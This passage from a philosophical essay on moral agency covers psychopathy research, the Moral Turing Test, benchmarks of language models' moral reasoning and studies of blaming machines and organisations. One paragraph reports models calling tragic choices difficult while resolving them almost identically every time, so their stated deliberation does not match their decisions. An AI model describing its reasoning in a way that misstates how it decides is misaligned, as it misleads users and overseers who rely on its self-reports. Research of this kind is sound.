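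Even those figures may overstate the gap in moral knowledge. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as the psychopathic answer, but a utilitarian would give the same answer.

Some studies suggest that psychopathic traits affect what people would do more than what they judge to be right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 students dilemmas and asked whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the view that psychopaths know right from wrong and don't care, though the participants were students answering a questionnaire, and they only predicted what they would do in imaginary cases.

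Other results suggest a gap in understanding. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harms more permissible than other offenders did. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes young offenders with psychopathic traits who could distinguish moral rules from social ones but rated moral violations as less serious than other adolescents did. Someone can know which acts count as morally wrong and still misjudge how much a victim's suffering matters.

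Researchers have recently begun to question whether psychopaths lack feeling for others. In *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and three colleagues reviewed 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with the checklist. Of the studies' 1,672 results, 89% showed no statistically significant effect. Larsen's book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) claims that research has never confirmed any of the common beliefs about psychopaths.

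The review gives good reason to doubt that most people with high psychopathy scores are incapable of empathy, but counting non-significant results can't show that there is no difference. If psychopathy made no difference, about 84 of the 1,672 results should have been significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but 182 were. The excess could reflect a small real effect or, as suggested in the review, researchers trying several analyses and reporting the ones that gave significant results. Many of the tests were also questionnaires in which people described their own empathy, which is a poor method for a group whose diagnostic criteria include lying.

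Offenders' poor empathy scores may not be due to psychopathy either. Campos, Pasion and colleagues pooled 477 records in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* and found that antisocial groups had more trouble working out what others feel (cognitive empathy) than sharing those feelings (affective empathy).

### Reacting to the word "murder"

Psychopaths may say whatever suits them, so in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* Sinnott-Armstrong recommends a test that is hard to fake. He and his collaborators showed prisoners words such as "murder" and measured whether these words made a negative response to the next item more likely. Prisoners with low psychopathy scores showed this effect. The effect was weak or absent in those with high scores, although unpleasant words with no moral meaning affected them normally. The response takes less than a second, so the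 prisoners could hardly have controlled it.

Sinnott-Armstrong worked on the forced-choice study, which found too little evidence to conclude that psychopaths cannot know what is wrong. He now argues that they don't appreciate that their acts are wrong. Many legal systems excuse a defendant whose mental disorder left him unable to appreciate that his conduct was wrong, even if he knew it was prohibited. Sinnott-Armstrong would therefore have courts find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure institutions for treatment.

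The experiment is better evidence about feeling than about understanding. A pathologist who has examined hundreds of murder victims might stop reacting to the word "murder", but she would still know why murder is wrong. Her reaction presumably faded after she had learned this, whereas a psychopath may never have had it. But that difference shows that a psychopath doesn't understand only if the early reaction is necessary for learning why murder is wrong, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to help establish.

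### Levy's case for excusing psychopaths

Levy suspects that many psychopaths have learned how others classify wrongs without accepting those classifications themselves. He argues that people who see moral wrongs only as breaches of other people's rules are not fully to blame for committing them, because what an act expresses depends on the reasons its agent was aware of. An ordinary mugger knows that his victim's distress is a moral reason to stop, and disregards it. A psychopath who has never recognised distress as a moral reason can't disregard it as one, even if he knows that the victim is distressed.

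Levy imagines a psychopath who doesn't bother to join the hunt for escaped slaves, although his community expects everyone to help. He has broken what his neighbours consider a moral rule, but nobody should condemn him, because the rule is not a genuine moral demand. Levy says that breaking a genuine moral rule looks the same to the man, because in both cases he ignores something that matters to other people but not to him. Huck is different because he believes the local rule but can't bring himself to betray Jim.

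But the two situations don't look quite the same to the psychopath, because he knows that stabbing someone causes pain and that staying at home hurts nobody. Levy would answer that the psychopath doesn't see this pain as a moral reason against stabbing. Even so, the psychopath has noticed what makes the stabbing wrong and has done it anyway.

Levy's other argument is about planning. Some psychopaths seem unable to project themselves into the past or future. One prisoner said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he had no qualifications for any of them. Levy infers that a person who cannot pursue long-term plans cannot fully grasp that his victims have them, and so cannot intend the special harm of ruining someone's life. He compares harm done by such a person to hurting an animal.

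This seems doubtful. Levy mentions a man who conned elderly women and thought they had got their money's worth. To win an old woman's trust, a swindler has to know roughly what she hopes for, such as company or a secure retirement. He may understand her plans well and still not care about them. Levy concedes that his argument may not cover the more successful psychopaths, who can plan, and he accepts that blame should vary with the degree of impairment.

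### Talbert's case for blaming them

Talbert thinks that a psychopath can show enough ill will to deserve blame, because he can weigh reasons. For example, a psychopath who wants a beer might treat this as a reason to rob a shop and decide that the shopkeeper's fear is no reason not to. He cannot judge her fear to be morally unimportant, because he doesn't think in moral terms. But he has taken a position on how much she matters, and she has good reason to resent it.

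The philosopher Dana Nelkin replies that failing to respect someone is not the same as disrespecting them. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature whose only practical thoughts are about what tastes good. If Psychlops eats a man, it gives no weight to his life, but it is ferocious rather than malicious. Nelkin doubts that a psychopath can show any more ill will than Psychlops does. Talbert answers that psychopaths live among people as colleagues, rivals and relatives, and can hurt someone precisely because the victim doesn't want to be hurt.

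Talbert also compares two people who injure someone to get what they want. Neither considers whether the injury is justified, though one could have and the other, a psychopath, could not. Talbert sees no reason why only the first should be open to resentment, since both knew what they were doing and acted for the same purpose. But the first person's unused ability could still matter, because unused abilities often make a difference to blame. A woman who forgets her friend's birthday may deserve a complaint because she could have remembered, whereas a friend with dementia does not. The psychopath differs from the friend with dementia, however, because he knows whom he is hurting and she doesn't know that she is letting anyone down.

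Nelkin also imagines a psychopath who enjoys seeing people happy and gives them treats only for the pleasure of watching. She says he isn't kind, because he does nothing for their sake, and concludes by symmetry that a psychopath who enjoys causing pain isn't cruel. Talbert replies that people could still feel something like gratitude towards such a man, since he is drawn to what is in fact good. That gratitude may be all that a stranger owes anyone, but it resembles what people feel towards a rescue dog that loves searching as a game. The symmetry looks weak, because kindness requires caring about another person's good, while enjoying someone's agony seems cruel whatever else the person enjoying it thinks.

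Part of this dispute may be about which emotion is appropriate. Talbert says that even if full resentment requires its target to be capable of moral understanding, a closely related response would still be appropriate. For Strawson, resentment involves a demand for regard. But a victim can hate what the psychopath thinks of her, and say so, without expecting him to understand her objection.

David Shoemaker's distinctions allow such a mixed answer. He adds answerability to Watson's attributability and accountability. Someone is answerable for an act if it reflects his judgement about what he had reason to do, and accountable for it if he is capable of regard for others and the act shows how much he has. Sinnott-Armstrong, who draws on Shoemaker, thinks that psychopaths' acts are attributable to them but that psychopaths are not accountable. They seem to be only partly answerable. The man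 who robbed the shop can explain why he chose that shop and that night, but if asked why he ignored the shopkeeper's fear, he can only say that it made no difference to him.

This answer fits a psychopath with no moral feeling at all better than it fits the people in prison. If Larsen and his colleagues are right, many prisoners who score above the threshold for psychopathy can feel for their victims, and a court would be wrong to excuse them because of their score.

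### Concern for reasons or concern for people?

Philosophers have compared psychopathy with autism to find out what psychopaths are missing. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett accepted the then-common view that autistic people have difficulty with empathy. Yet many autistic people care deeply about doing right, and some work out by reasoning what others pick up at once. Kennett inferred that moral agency can rest on a concern to do what one has reason to do, much as Kant thought, and that psychopaths lack this concern. Its absence would also explain why some psychopaths are as careless with their own futures as with other people's.

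Elisa Aaltola drew a different conclusion in *Affective Empathy as Core Moral Agency* (2014), that affective empathy is central to moral agency. She argued that psychopaths can often work out what others feel, and use this to manipulate them, but don't share the feeling. Autistic people may struggle to read others but are upset when they realise that someone is suffering.

Both arguments depend on generalisations about autistic people. Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism* calls it a harmful myth that they lack empathy. It says their affective empathy is often intact or even heightened, and that traditional tests miss how they experience and express it. If so, Kennett's examples don't show that someone can be a moral agent without empathy, because the people she describes may have had it.

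Kennett is denying that empathy is necessary, though, so one conscientious person who clearly didn't share others' feelings would be enough to make her case, whatever is true of autistic people in general. Aaltola's claim is harder to establish. It requires that psychopaths lack affective empathy, which the 2025 review makes uncertain, and that this lack causes their wrongdoing, rather than, for example, their impulsiveness. She could reply that her argument concerns only psychopaths who lack affective empathy. Semler would still say that an agent can count another's pain as a reason without sharing it.

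### Feeling things, but not for others

Psychopaths are conscious, unlike Véliz's moral zombie. They feel pain, enjoy a meal and get bored in prison. A rapist quoted by Levy said he didn't understand his victims' fear because he had been scared himself, "and it wasn't unpleasant". He had felt something, even if it was not what they felt. If the pure case exists, being conscious is not enough to make someone care about what other people experience.

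If a psychopath passed every test on Hills's list, that wouldn't show that an agent could understand morality without having any experiences. Véliz could say that he understood what was wrong with torture because he had once had toothache, and no study of psychopaths could prove her wrong, because all psychopaths have felt some similar pain. The case can count against Aaltola's demand for affective empathy, but it doesn't test Semler's claim about unconscious agents.

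Psychopaths also have interests. Prison makes their lives worse, a jailer can wrong them, and some of them may behave better to avoid going back. None of this is true of a mail filter, so arguments for punishing psychopaths don't carry over to software. Talbert's argument for blaming them is also hard to apply to software. It relies on the psychopath's judgement that his victim's interests don't count, and the filter that blocks all Welsh mail has made no such judgement about the people who write in Welsh.

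Levy's objection to the forced-choice test applies to any agent that has learned how people use the word "wrong". Such an agent might sort a list of familiar misdeeds correctly, whether or not it believes that any of them is wrong. A tester would learn more from an unfamiliar case, especially one in which the usual verdict is mistaken and the agent has to explain why.

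## What do experiments on machines' moral answers, and on blaming machines, show?

Levy's doubt about the prisoners in the forced-choice test applies to language models too, since they have learned how people use the word "wrong" from an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers have tried for some years to find out whether the models' moral answers depend on anything more than this. Others have studied whether people who deal with machines blame a machine that does harm.

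### A Turing test about morality

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test. As in Turing's test, a questioner converses with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which, but the conversation is only about morality. If questioners can't identify the machine more often than chance, the machine counts as a moral agent by this criterion. The test was meant to avoid disagreements about ethical standards. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree on whether a questioner guessed correctly, even though they may never agree on how a good agent would behave.

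The test draws the line for moral agency in a different place than Floridi and Sanders do. Their rescue dog fails because it can't talk, and W, the artificial agent that cured a patient, would fail if it couldn't discuss ethics. A program that only talks might pass, but Allen didn't assume it would understand what it was saying. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) distinguished following moral principles from understanding them, and thought even the first was a remote prospect for machines.

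A machine could also fail by answering too well. Allen and his co-authors therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides which answers are morally better and the machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the person's. This solves that problem, but judges then need an ethical standard to compare the answers, which Allen and his co-authors had wanted to avoid. Philosophers still debate the original idea. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot contrasted it with Turing's own test in 2024, and Bohn replied to her a year later.

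### Data without meaning

Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, predicted that computers would not pass the Moral Turing Test any time soon. He argued that moral judgement requires information, which he defined as data with meaning, and that computers process only the data.

Stahl gave the example of pushing an old lady off the pavement into the road. Perhaps a reckless skater was about to hit her, or she had asked for a push. The person who pushed her might have wanted a lorry to run her over, been startled by a bird, or been on drugs. The facts of any situation are endless. Stahl thought no algorithm could settle in advance which of them matter morally, and that people can tell because they are in the situation themselves.

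Stahl's other main reason comes from Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. To understand a word like "cruel", a computer would have to share in using and developing the language. But joining in moral discussions requires understanding them, which in turn requires joining in. Children get out of this circle by growing up among people who teach them. Stahl thought a computer would have to go through something similar, for which it would need a body, emotions, the ability to learn and an equal footing with other speakers. He doubted that programmers could supply the meaning from the top down.

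He said that all this applied to the computers of his day, and that it would be hard to show that no computer could ever understand meaning.

Of Stahl's arguments, the one about relevance has held up worst. Language models learned from examples, without anyone writing an algorithm to specify which facts matter, and recent experiments suggest that they pick out the morally relevant features of a written case quite well. But part of Stahl's point survives, because whoever writes up a case has already left out most of the facts. A description of the old lady's fall, for example, doesn't usually mention the colour of her coat, so picking out the relevant facts is easier from the description than from the scene itself.

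The argument about language is harder to assess. Models learned from how people use words, and people now repeat, dispute and act on what models write, so it is no longer obvious that computers are outside the language. Developers also train models on human judgements of their answers, which is a little like correcting a child. But unlike a chatbot, a child who says that sharing is fair may then have to give up half her cake.

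A text-only model still lacks a body and, as far as anyone knows, emotions. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether moral understanding requires them, so their absence doesn't settle whether models have moral understanding. Stahl's remaining reservation also still applies. He noted that a computer could convince an observer of its skill in moral reasoning, and that this would be little evidence of whether it acted morally.

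### GPT-4 and the philosophy students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, believed they were the first to run the test systematically. They analysed answers from 286 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. Half of the acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The acts came from Aharoni's earlier research with Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl on moral and conventional wrongs.

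A student on an introductory philosophy course wrote one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, wrote the other. The comparison favoured the students in one respect, because raters chose the best of 68 students' answers to each question, while the experimenters kept GPT-4's first answer.

Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. For each of ten qualities, they chose one passage or said they had no preference. The score for each quality could range from −10, if a participant always preferred the computer's passage, to +10, if they always preferred the human's. When the experimenters asked afterwards who might have written the passages, only seven people suggested a machine.

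| Quality | Median score |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | −3 |
| More rational | −2 |
| Participant agrees more | −2 |
| More trustworthy | −1 |
| More virtuous | −1 |
| Fairer | −1 |
| Written by a better person | −1 |
| More compassionate | 0 |
| More emotional | 0 |
| More biased | 0 |

The preference was consistent but not overwhelming. For example, someone who preferred the computer in five pairs, the student in three and neither in two would score −2.

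The experimenters then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant was right about seven pairs out of ten, and 80% were right more than half the time, although the experimenters had predicted that people would do no better than chance. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a passage about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, although it passed the comparative one.

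### Why the two results differ

The two results are compatible because people judge quality by which passage makes the better case, but they can identify the computer's passage by any difference, including differences that have nothing to do with morality. About 70% of participants mentioned word choice, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. People can identify a chess program in a similar way, when it plays better than any human could.

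A machine could equally pass the original test and fail the comparative one, because the original test measures resemblance to people, including their failings. If a machine had learned to talk about morality like a careless and rather prejudiced man, questioners might never identify it, but people wouldn't want its advice. The result also depends on what the participants knew about chatbots. Someone who had read many chatbot answers might have recognised GPT-4's style at once, but that wouldn't have made its moral reasoning any worse.

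Neither result shows that GPT-4 understood why robbery is wrong. Participants judged the writer of GPT-4's answers "more virtuous" from only a few sentences. The compassion scores may have been level because the experiment gave neither writer anyone to be kind to. Ben could have done well too if he had memorised his grandmother's explanations. The experimenters asked for one answer to each question and allowed no follow-up, so nobody could find out whether the writer of a good answer could apply it to another case.

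Newer models write more capably than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but a better-written answer would leave the same doubt about where it came from. Much of the later research has tried to address that doubt.

### Right answers for the right reasons

Researchers now distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is basing them on morally relevant considerations. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas, other Google DeepMind researchers and academics from several universities argued that existing tests measure only performance. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." He doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

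The first concern of *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) is the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Models have probably been trained on the standard moral tests and the commentary on them, so Haas and her colleagues want new cases that would reveal whether a model is relying on familiar patterns. One case involves artificial insemination and tangled kinship, which a model might presumably condemn as incest merely because it sounds like incest.

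They also want testers to vary each case. As UAB Reporter explains, lying to one's husband is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference. A competent judge should respond to the first change and ignore the second. Moral standards also vary between cultures, so testers may need different evaluations for different places. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints, which makes it hard to say whose competence a test has measured.

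"Competence" can include motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models lack competence in this sense. Haas and her colleagues propose tests of something narrower, the link between an answer and the considerations that support it.

Some evidence suggests that models' statements about morality can fail to match their decisions. According to a media release from Harvard's Ash Center, models described certain tragic choices as difficult but resolved them almost identically every time. People who are truly undecided choose roughly at random. The researchers accuse the models of "shedding crocodile tears", which may be too harsh, since a judge can find a case agonising and still reach the same verdict whenever she reconsiders it. But a model's description of a choice as hard is evidently a poor guide to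 whether it might have chosen differently.

### Verdicts that changed with the labels

An answer that changes for no good reason is a clearer sign that something is wrong. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study that had asked models whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. That study had concluded that models largely share human preferences, such as saving people before pets. Oh and Demberg gave the same scenarios to LLaMa2-7B, a small model from 2023, and relabelled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model then chose (B) almost whenever it gave a valid answer, and most of its apparent preferences reversed. It had seemed to favour the old over the young under one set of labels, but the labels affected its choices more than the ages did.

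This is good evidence that the small model had no settled view about whom to save, but not good evidence about the models of 2026. Oh and Demberg's more lasting point is that a table of a model's "values" may reflect how the questions were laid out.

In psychological experiments, the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise seemed to alter people's moral judgements. Inspired by these experiments, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added short emotional texts to moral questions without changing any fact that mattered. The additions shifted models' judgements by over 30% in some cases. Sad or unpleasant texts made models less likely to choose the helpful option, and cheerful ones made them more likely to.

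### A thousand cases with distractions

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion using some of the same emotional texts. Their test, MORPH-1K, concerns moral sensitivity, the ability to identify the morally relevant features of a situation. They wanted to avoid two common ways of marking answers, using people and using another language model. Human markers are expensive, and many online participants now get AI to answer for them. Using a language model as the marker assumes that it already has the ability being tested.

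The researchers did not mark the answers right or wrong. A judge who is sensitive to moral features should name the same ones when someone adds irrelevant material to a case, and researchers can check this without deciding which features are correct.

The researchers had a language model write short moral cases covering five broad concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in settings ranging from private life to the treatment of outsiders, and kept 1,000 of them. They made noisy versions by placing an unrelated negative, neutral or positive story before the case, adding irrelevant details to it, or putting it after an unrelated chat. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version. Each model answered three times, and the researchers combined its answers into one list.

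To compare the lists, the researchers used an embedding, which turns a piece of text into a long series of numbers, in this case 4,096 of them. Texts with similar meanings should get series that point in similar directions. For two such series u and v, the measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Two features score 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature on one list gets the score of its closest match on the other, and the similarity of the lists is the average of these scores. Suppose a model lists two features of Ruth's case, that she broke a promise and that Sam missed his interview. If their closest matches on the noisy list score 0.9 and 0.8, the similarity is 0.85.

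Any two lists of moral features will share some vocabulary, so a score of 0.85 means little without a baseline. The researchers therefore compared each model's answers across unrelated cases and found an average similarity between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. They treated this as a floor, since a noisy list that scored no higher would be no closer to the original than a list about some other case.

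All eight models stayed well above their floors, with average scores from 0.80 to 0.86. The noise changed the number of features the model listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise type, but Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided up the same content differently. They also tested a much smaller model, whose scores fell to the floor or below it in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

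However, scoring above the floor shows only that a distracted model is still discussing the right case. To judge how much the noise affects a model's lists, it would help to know how similar two of them are without added noise. If that figure were 0.87, a score of 0.85 would be excellent, but if it were 0.98, the noise would have done some damage.

The result is also consistent with the finding that emotional texts shift models' judgements, because MORPH-1K has models identify features, not give verdicts. A tired magistrate may notice the same facts she would when rested but weigh them differently, and so pass a harsher sentence. Models might do the same, although the results may also differ because the two experiments didn't test the same models in the same way.

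### What Hills's account would add

For Hills, understanding why Ruth acted wrongly includes being able to give the right reason and draw the right conclusion, both in her case and in similar ones. MORPH-1K bears on the ability to give the right reason. A model that blamed the crowded pool whenever someone mentioned the pool could not do this reliably, so the test can reveal a lack of understanding. But it can't establish understanding, as Kilov and colleagues recognise, because a model that produced the same vague list for every version of a case would look perfectly stable.

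A fuller test would also change a morally relevant detail. If the new version says that Sam released Ruth from her promise the night before, a model that understands the case should stop saying that she wronged him, and explain why. If it says instead that the pool had blue tiles, the model's verdict and reason should not change. A model that gave only a vague list would handle the tiles correctly but fail when Ruth was released from her promise, and a model that reacted to every new detail would do the opposite. The tester could then move on to the case of Carl and his neighbour's cat.

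Someone would have to read the answers to this test, because the embedding would be a poor way to mark them. It might rate "Ruth broke her promise" and "Sam released Ruth from her promise" as similar because they use nearly the same words, even though Sam's release means Ruth no longer does wrong by not keeping the promise. Zhu and Lazar, who use embeddings in another study of moral reasoning, warn that embeddings can miss morally important differences.

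If a model passed tests on a wide range of unfamiliar cases, Hills's account would give good grounds for saying that it understood why those acts were right or wrong. Véliz would still object that it didn't know what suffering was. Passing also wouldn't show that the model would act on its understanding. Kilov and colleagues limit their claims to "analytical" competence, reasoning about cases in text, and say that practical competence doesn't follow.

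### Marking the reasoning

Other researchers have assessed the reasoning itself. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise most evaluations for checking only whether models agree with human judgements. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, proposed testing five abilities instead: identifying relevant features, weighing them, connecting them with moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when more information is needed. The last is a useful addition to Hills's list. It is needed in Stahl's example, where the sensible response to hearing that a man pushed an old lady into the road is to ask why.

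MoReBench (2025) is one of the largest attempts to grade moral reasoning. Philosophers wrote marking schemes for 1,000 dilemmas, and the public schemes have 10 to 30 criteria each. An automated judge checks whether a model's answer meets each criterion. Leading models met only about 60–75% of the criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this understates what models can do. The models' essays were marked against the philosophers' lists of considerations, but a good answer to a dilemma doesn't mention every consideration. So they asked the models to write marking schemes too. On a sample of 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's schemes covered 89% of the philosophers' criteria by weight, although its essays had scored 70.9%. They also found that 44% of the human schemes broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these schemes to follow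 the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the low scores were partly due to the marking. But the new task may be too easy. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2% of the human criteria, more than the 83.6% covered by the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. But LLaMA's essays scored only 53.5%, against 71.9% for Gemini's. Listing considerations that might matter in a dilemma seems to require mainly broad knowledge of what people say about dilemmas. Ben might do it well after years of listening to his grandmother. The essays separate the models more clearly, probably because writing one requires deciding what matters most and reaching a conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that these are different tasks and that models are worse at the essays.

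The hopeful results also come from a small group of researchers, since Lazar is an author of both this study and MORPH-1K. But critics can dismiss any success by saying that the models must have imitated the right answer. To avoid using the distinction between competence and performance as an excuse, they have to say beforehand what a competent model would do that an imitator wouldn't. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* takes a step toward this by proposing structural conditions for competence that don't depend on first deciding which moral answers are right.

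### Do people blame machines?

People might treat machines as moral agents whatever these tests show. Bertram Malle and his colleagues asked participants to imagine a runaway train carrying four miners. A repairman, or a repair robot in another version, could divert the train onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. Participants had a stronger expectation that the robot would sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They were apparently willing to apply moral norms to a robot, though not quite the same ones as to a person.

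Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart studied why people blame machines. In one experiment, they described an AI system that uses a new fertiliser that might poison people, and they varied the abilities the system was said to have. Participants were willing to blame the system. How much they blamed it depended strongly on whether they thought it knew about the risk, which in turn depended on how sophisticated it seemed.

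*The AI Double Standard* (2024) compared reactions to a chatbot and a human assistant that had each done something immoral or morally neutral. After the immoral act, participants attributed more "negative moral agency", roughly a capacity for doing wrong, to both, but the increase was larger for the chatbot. Their beliefs that the assistant could do good and that others could wrong it both fell more sharply if it was human. One explanation is that everybody already knows people can behave badly, so a bad act reveals more about a chatbot. The subtitle, *Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One*, describes a further effect, in which blame spreads from one machine to others that weren't involved.

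The participants who compared GPT-4 with the students also showed signs of this willingness. When Aharoni and colleagues asked them how far AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share, the average answer was 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same people thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious, with an average of 2.28. Himma, who thinks it makes sense to blame only beings that can feel pride or shame, would find this combination confused. But some participants may have meant that the company should pay for the damage, and the question didn't let them say so.

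### From blame to blameworthiness

None of these experiments shows that a machine deserves blame. They measure what people think, and people can sincerely blame something that isn't guilty, as the courts that once tried animals may have done.

The fertiliser experiment helps explain how such a mistake could come about. If people blame a system because they believe it knew the risk, their blame is mistaken by their own standards when that belief is false. Participants read the experimenters' description of what the system could do. Outside the laboratory, people may judge a machine's abilities by its fluent speech or its advertising, and so might blame a chatbot for knowingly giving dangerous advice when it did not know the advice was dangerous.

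Even if everyone came to resent robots, that wouldn't be enough to make robots responsible. Someone influenced by Strawson might object that being responsible is a matter of how people treat one another, but the pleas that Strawson describes, such as "He didn't know", show that resentment can be misplaced even if everyone shares it. Experimenters could learn more by telling participants how the repair robot worked and then asking them again. If the participants blamed it less, their earlier blame probably rested on a false picture of the robot. If they blamed it as much as before, the experimenters would still need to ask what for, since some might mean only that the robot was the part that failed.

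Stahl thought there might be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they were not moral agents. He had practical reasons in mind, such as the difficulty of tracing a machine's actions to a particular person. A society could adopt this practice for convenience, as it does when it fines a car's registered owner without asking who was driving. The practice would therefore not be evidence that computers are moral agents.

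## What is gained or lost by calling organisations and software moral agents?

People blamed organisations long before anyone thought of blaming a computer. A company that dumps solvent in a river may face a fine, a boycott and demands for an apology, although it feels no guilt beyond what its directors and staff feel. Floridi counts organisations among his artificial agents because a company meets all three of his conditions: it deals with its employees and other firms, changes its own state through internal decisions, and revises its strategies when they fail. Its moral threshold is a list of expectations, such as equal opportunity for staff and honesty towards other companies, which nobody has yet turned into a formula.

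The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company is more than a name for its members, so judging the company is not just a quick way of judging them.

### A board that disagrees with its members

Suppose the three board members of a housing association have to decide whether to replace an old boiler. They have agreed to replace it if and only if the boiler is dangerous (p) and the association can afford a new one (q). Joan accepts both claims, Martin accepts only p, and Ines accepts only q.

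| | Is the boiler dangerous? (p) | Can we afford a new one? (q) | Should we replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Martin | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. If the board adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the boiler is dangerous, that it can afford a new one, that it should replace the boiler if both are true, and that it should not replace the boiler.

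The board could vote only on whether the old boiler is safe and whether there is enough money for a new one, and let the answers decide what it does. It would then buy a new boiler even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on the purchase and keep the old boiler. But it couldn't then tell the tenants that the boiler was safe or that money was short, because a majority rejects each explanation.

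In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule meeting three conditions can guarantee that a group's views will be complete and consistent. The conditions are that the rule accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives the members equal weight, and settles every proposition in the same way, by looking only at the votes on that proposition. To act coherently, a group must therefore sometimes take a position on a question that differs from what most of its members think.

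The board can even order a boiler that all three members oppose buying. Suppose it adds a third condition, that the builders can finish before winter, and each member rejects a different one of the three. Two of the three members accept each condition, so a board that votes on the conditions orders the boiler.

List and Pettit conclude that a group can be an agent with beliefs and aims of its own. These depend on what the members think, but the group's view on a given question doesn't depend only on the members' views on that question. List and Pettit go further than Floridi in holding that a group can be morally responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the considerations involved, and controls what it does.

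### Who does the understanding?

A critic can argue that an organisation's members supply all of its understanding. A housing association's board learns that a boiler is dangerous only because somebody on it knows that carbon monoxide can kill a family in their sleep and understands why that matters. If the association later apologises to the tenants, a person has to write the letter, and the apology means little if nobody there is sorry.

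The critic seems right about this, and the voting example doesn't show otherwise. The same conflict could arise among three sensors connected to a sprinkler that should run only if a room is both hot and smoky. If one sensor detects both, another only heat and the third only smoke, the majorities conflict just as the board's do, though no sensor understands anything. The example shows that a group's position can differ from its members' positions, but not that the group understands its position.

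A group may not need understanding of its own to be an agent that others can reason with, because its members' understanding may be enough. When a tenant complains to a housing association, the members can understand the complaint and use the board's procedures to change the association's decision. If they understood the complaint but had no way to act on it, the association would be a poor candidate for responsibility.

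Organisations give mindless morality less support than they first seem to. People ask a company to answer for itself partly because, unlike a mail filter, it contains people who can see what it has done. A company that left every decision to software would be a better example for Floridi, since nobody inside it could understand a complaint. People might still sue or criticise it, but they would probably want to speak to its owner.

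### When nobody seems to be guilty

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found fault at every level of the company. But the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed, because the court required proof that a senior individual was guilty and the prosecutors didn't have it.

Floridi thinks software makes cases like this common. Teams write it, managers' decisions may matter as much as programmers', and testers may miss faults. Some components come from other suppliers, and maintenance keeps changing the code after its original programmers have left. Programs can also write other programs, or interact in ways nobody could foresee. In Floridi's view, these facts pose "insurmountable difficulties" for the claim that some human is always accountable. If people can name the program itself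 as the source of a harm, they can stop searching for a guilty individual who may not exist. They are also less likely to hold someone responsible merely because they feel somebody must be.

One benefit of calling organisations and software moral agents is that it can spare innocent people from blame. After an accident, the easiest person to blame is often whoever touched the controls last. If an investigator can write that a dispensing program was the source of an overdose, they don't have to pretend that the pharmacist on duty could have prevented it.

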